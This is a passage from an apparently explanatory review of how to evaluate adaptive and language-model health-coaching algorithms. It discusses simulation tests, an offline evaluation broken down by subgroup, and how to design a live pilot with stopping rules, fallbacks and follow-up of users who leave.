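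Zhao argues that varying the reward should be a main analysis, because if small changes produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its reward rather than a best policy. Zhao also recommends that each study publish an "evidence card" giving the highest rung it reached and the policies it rejected. A team that trained ten coaches and released one would then have to report the other nine. The recommendations are sensible, but the review doesn't test whether such cards prevent bad deployments.

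Zhao lists silent deployment as one step before a controlled trial. In silent deployment, a policy makes choices on live data without acting on them. This could reveal missing data or strange recommendations, but not whether a coach's messages drive people away, because nobody receives them.

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing candidate algorithms in several simulated environments that differ in the effect of messages, the variety of users, changes over time and missing data. Teams could add different causes of dropout to that list.

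Gonzalez and colleagues tested their LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm in two simulated settings. A simple model did best when notifications had the same effect in every context, but did much worse than the alternatives when the effect depended strongly on context. The team's own algorithm did acceptably in both settings. The simulation timed its decisions using real participants' data, apparently regardless of what the algorithm sent, so the test couldn't show whether an algorithm makes people leave.

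A small study of a language-model health coach shows why subgroup results matter, and how little a small sample can establish. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used 280 rated replies from conversations with seven students. They estimated what would happen if the coach always used a tool, such as web search or data analysis, or never did. Always using one had the highest combined score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never. The differences by health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) were:

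| Always minus never using a tool | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High literacy, high self-efficacy | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high self-efficacy | −0.315 | −1.436 |

With seven people in four groups, each row may describe only one or two students. The 95% intervals for the two combined scores also overlap. The coach's logs didn't include the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate them. The overall ranking also depends on the reward, because never using a tool does better on the unweighted objective score (0.328 against 0.229). The study measured single replies, not dropout, so it supports reporting results by subgroup but not a rule about who should get tools.

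Their simulator also shows why it is useful to check the coach's guesses against the truth. Each simulated user had one of four hidden types, and a bonus for learning about the user early on shortened the time the coach took to identify the type. But the reported accuracy was between 4.5% and 7.5%. If that is the share of users classified correctly, the coach did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time.

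### What to watch in a live pilot

A pilot should randomise users between the old coach and the new one. Since nobody knows a real user's true response, the team has to rely on early response, such as how much more someone walks in the first two weeks than before joining. Everyone should have the old coach for those two weeks, because the new one could change who counts as a weak responder as well as who leaves. From week 3 onwards, the team can compare exits among weak early responders in the two groups. This design doesn't show how people react to the new coach on their first day, so a small extra group could start with it immediately.

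The team should write the stopping rule before the pilot starts. Suppose each coach has 100 weak early responders, and the team will withdraw the new coach if it loses at least 12 more of them than the old one within four weeks. If both coaches have a true dropout rate of 15%, the rule has about a 1% chance of triggering falsely. If the new coach's true rate is 30%, the rule triggers about 73% of the time. Also checking every week would raise the false-alarm rate. In a pilot of 75 people, with perhaps a dozen weak early responders per coach, this 15-point difference would be smaller than its standard error, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the new coach is no worse.

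The rule should also state what replaces the new coach. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* recommends fallback methods that keep some form of intervention going when software or data fail. In Oralytics, the fallback was to send or withhold messages at random. That is reasonable when a server fails, but if messages are driving people away, returning to the old coach is safer.

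Software faults can also look like dropout. Trella and colleagues warn that without monitoring, a fault could have left some participants without any prompts. Gonzalez and colleagues used monitoring to find a data-collection problem caused by software updates, and they fixed it within days. Before blaming the coach for a rise in exits, a team should confirm that its messages went out and that records of app visits arrived.

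The data available to the coach at each decision should also be stored. Ghosh and colleagues report that in one HeartSteps trial, step counts that arrived late overwrote the estimates the algorithm had used, so researchers could not reconstruct its decisions. Records of app visits that arrive late could similarly erase a period of apparent inactivity that the coach had responded to.

Finally, the team needs to follow people after they leave. At enrolment, it can ask permission to contact them later and to keep collecting data from their trackers. It should ask leavers from both groups the same short questions, including whether they had reached their goal and whether the messages bothered them. Zhao notes that missing responses can themselves reflect disengagement, so the team should report reply rates for each coach. If 60% of the old coach's leavers reply but only 30% of the new coach's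 do, the answers are not comparable. Tracker data would then be better evidence, if leavers from both groups wear their trackers about equally often.
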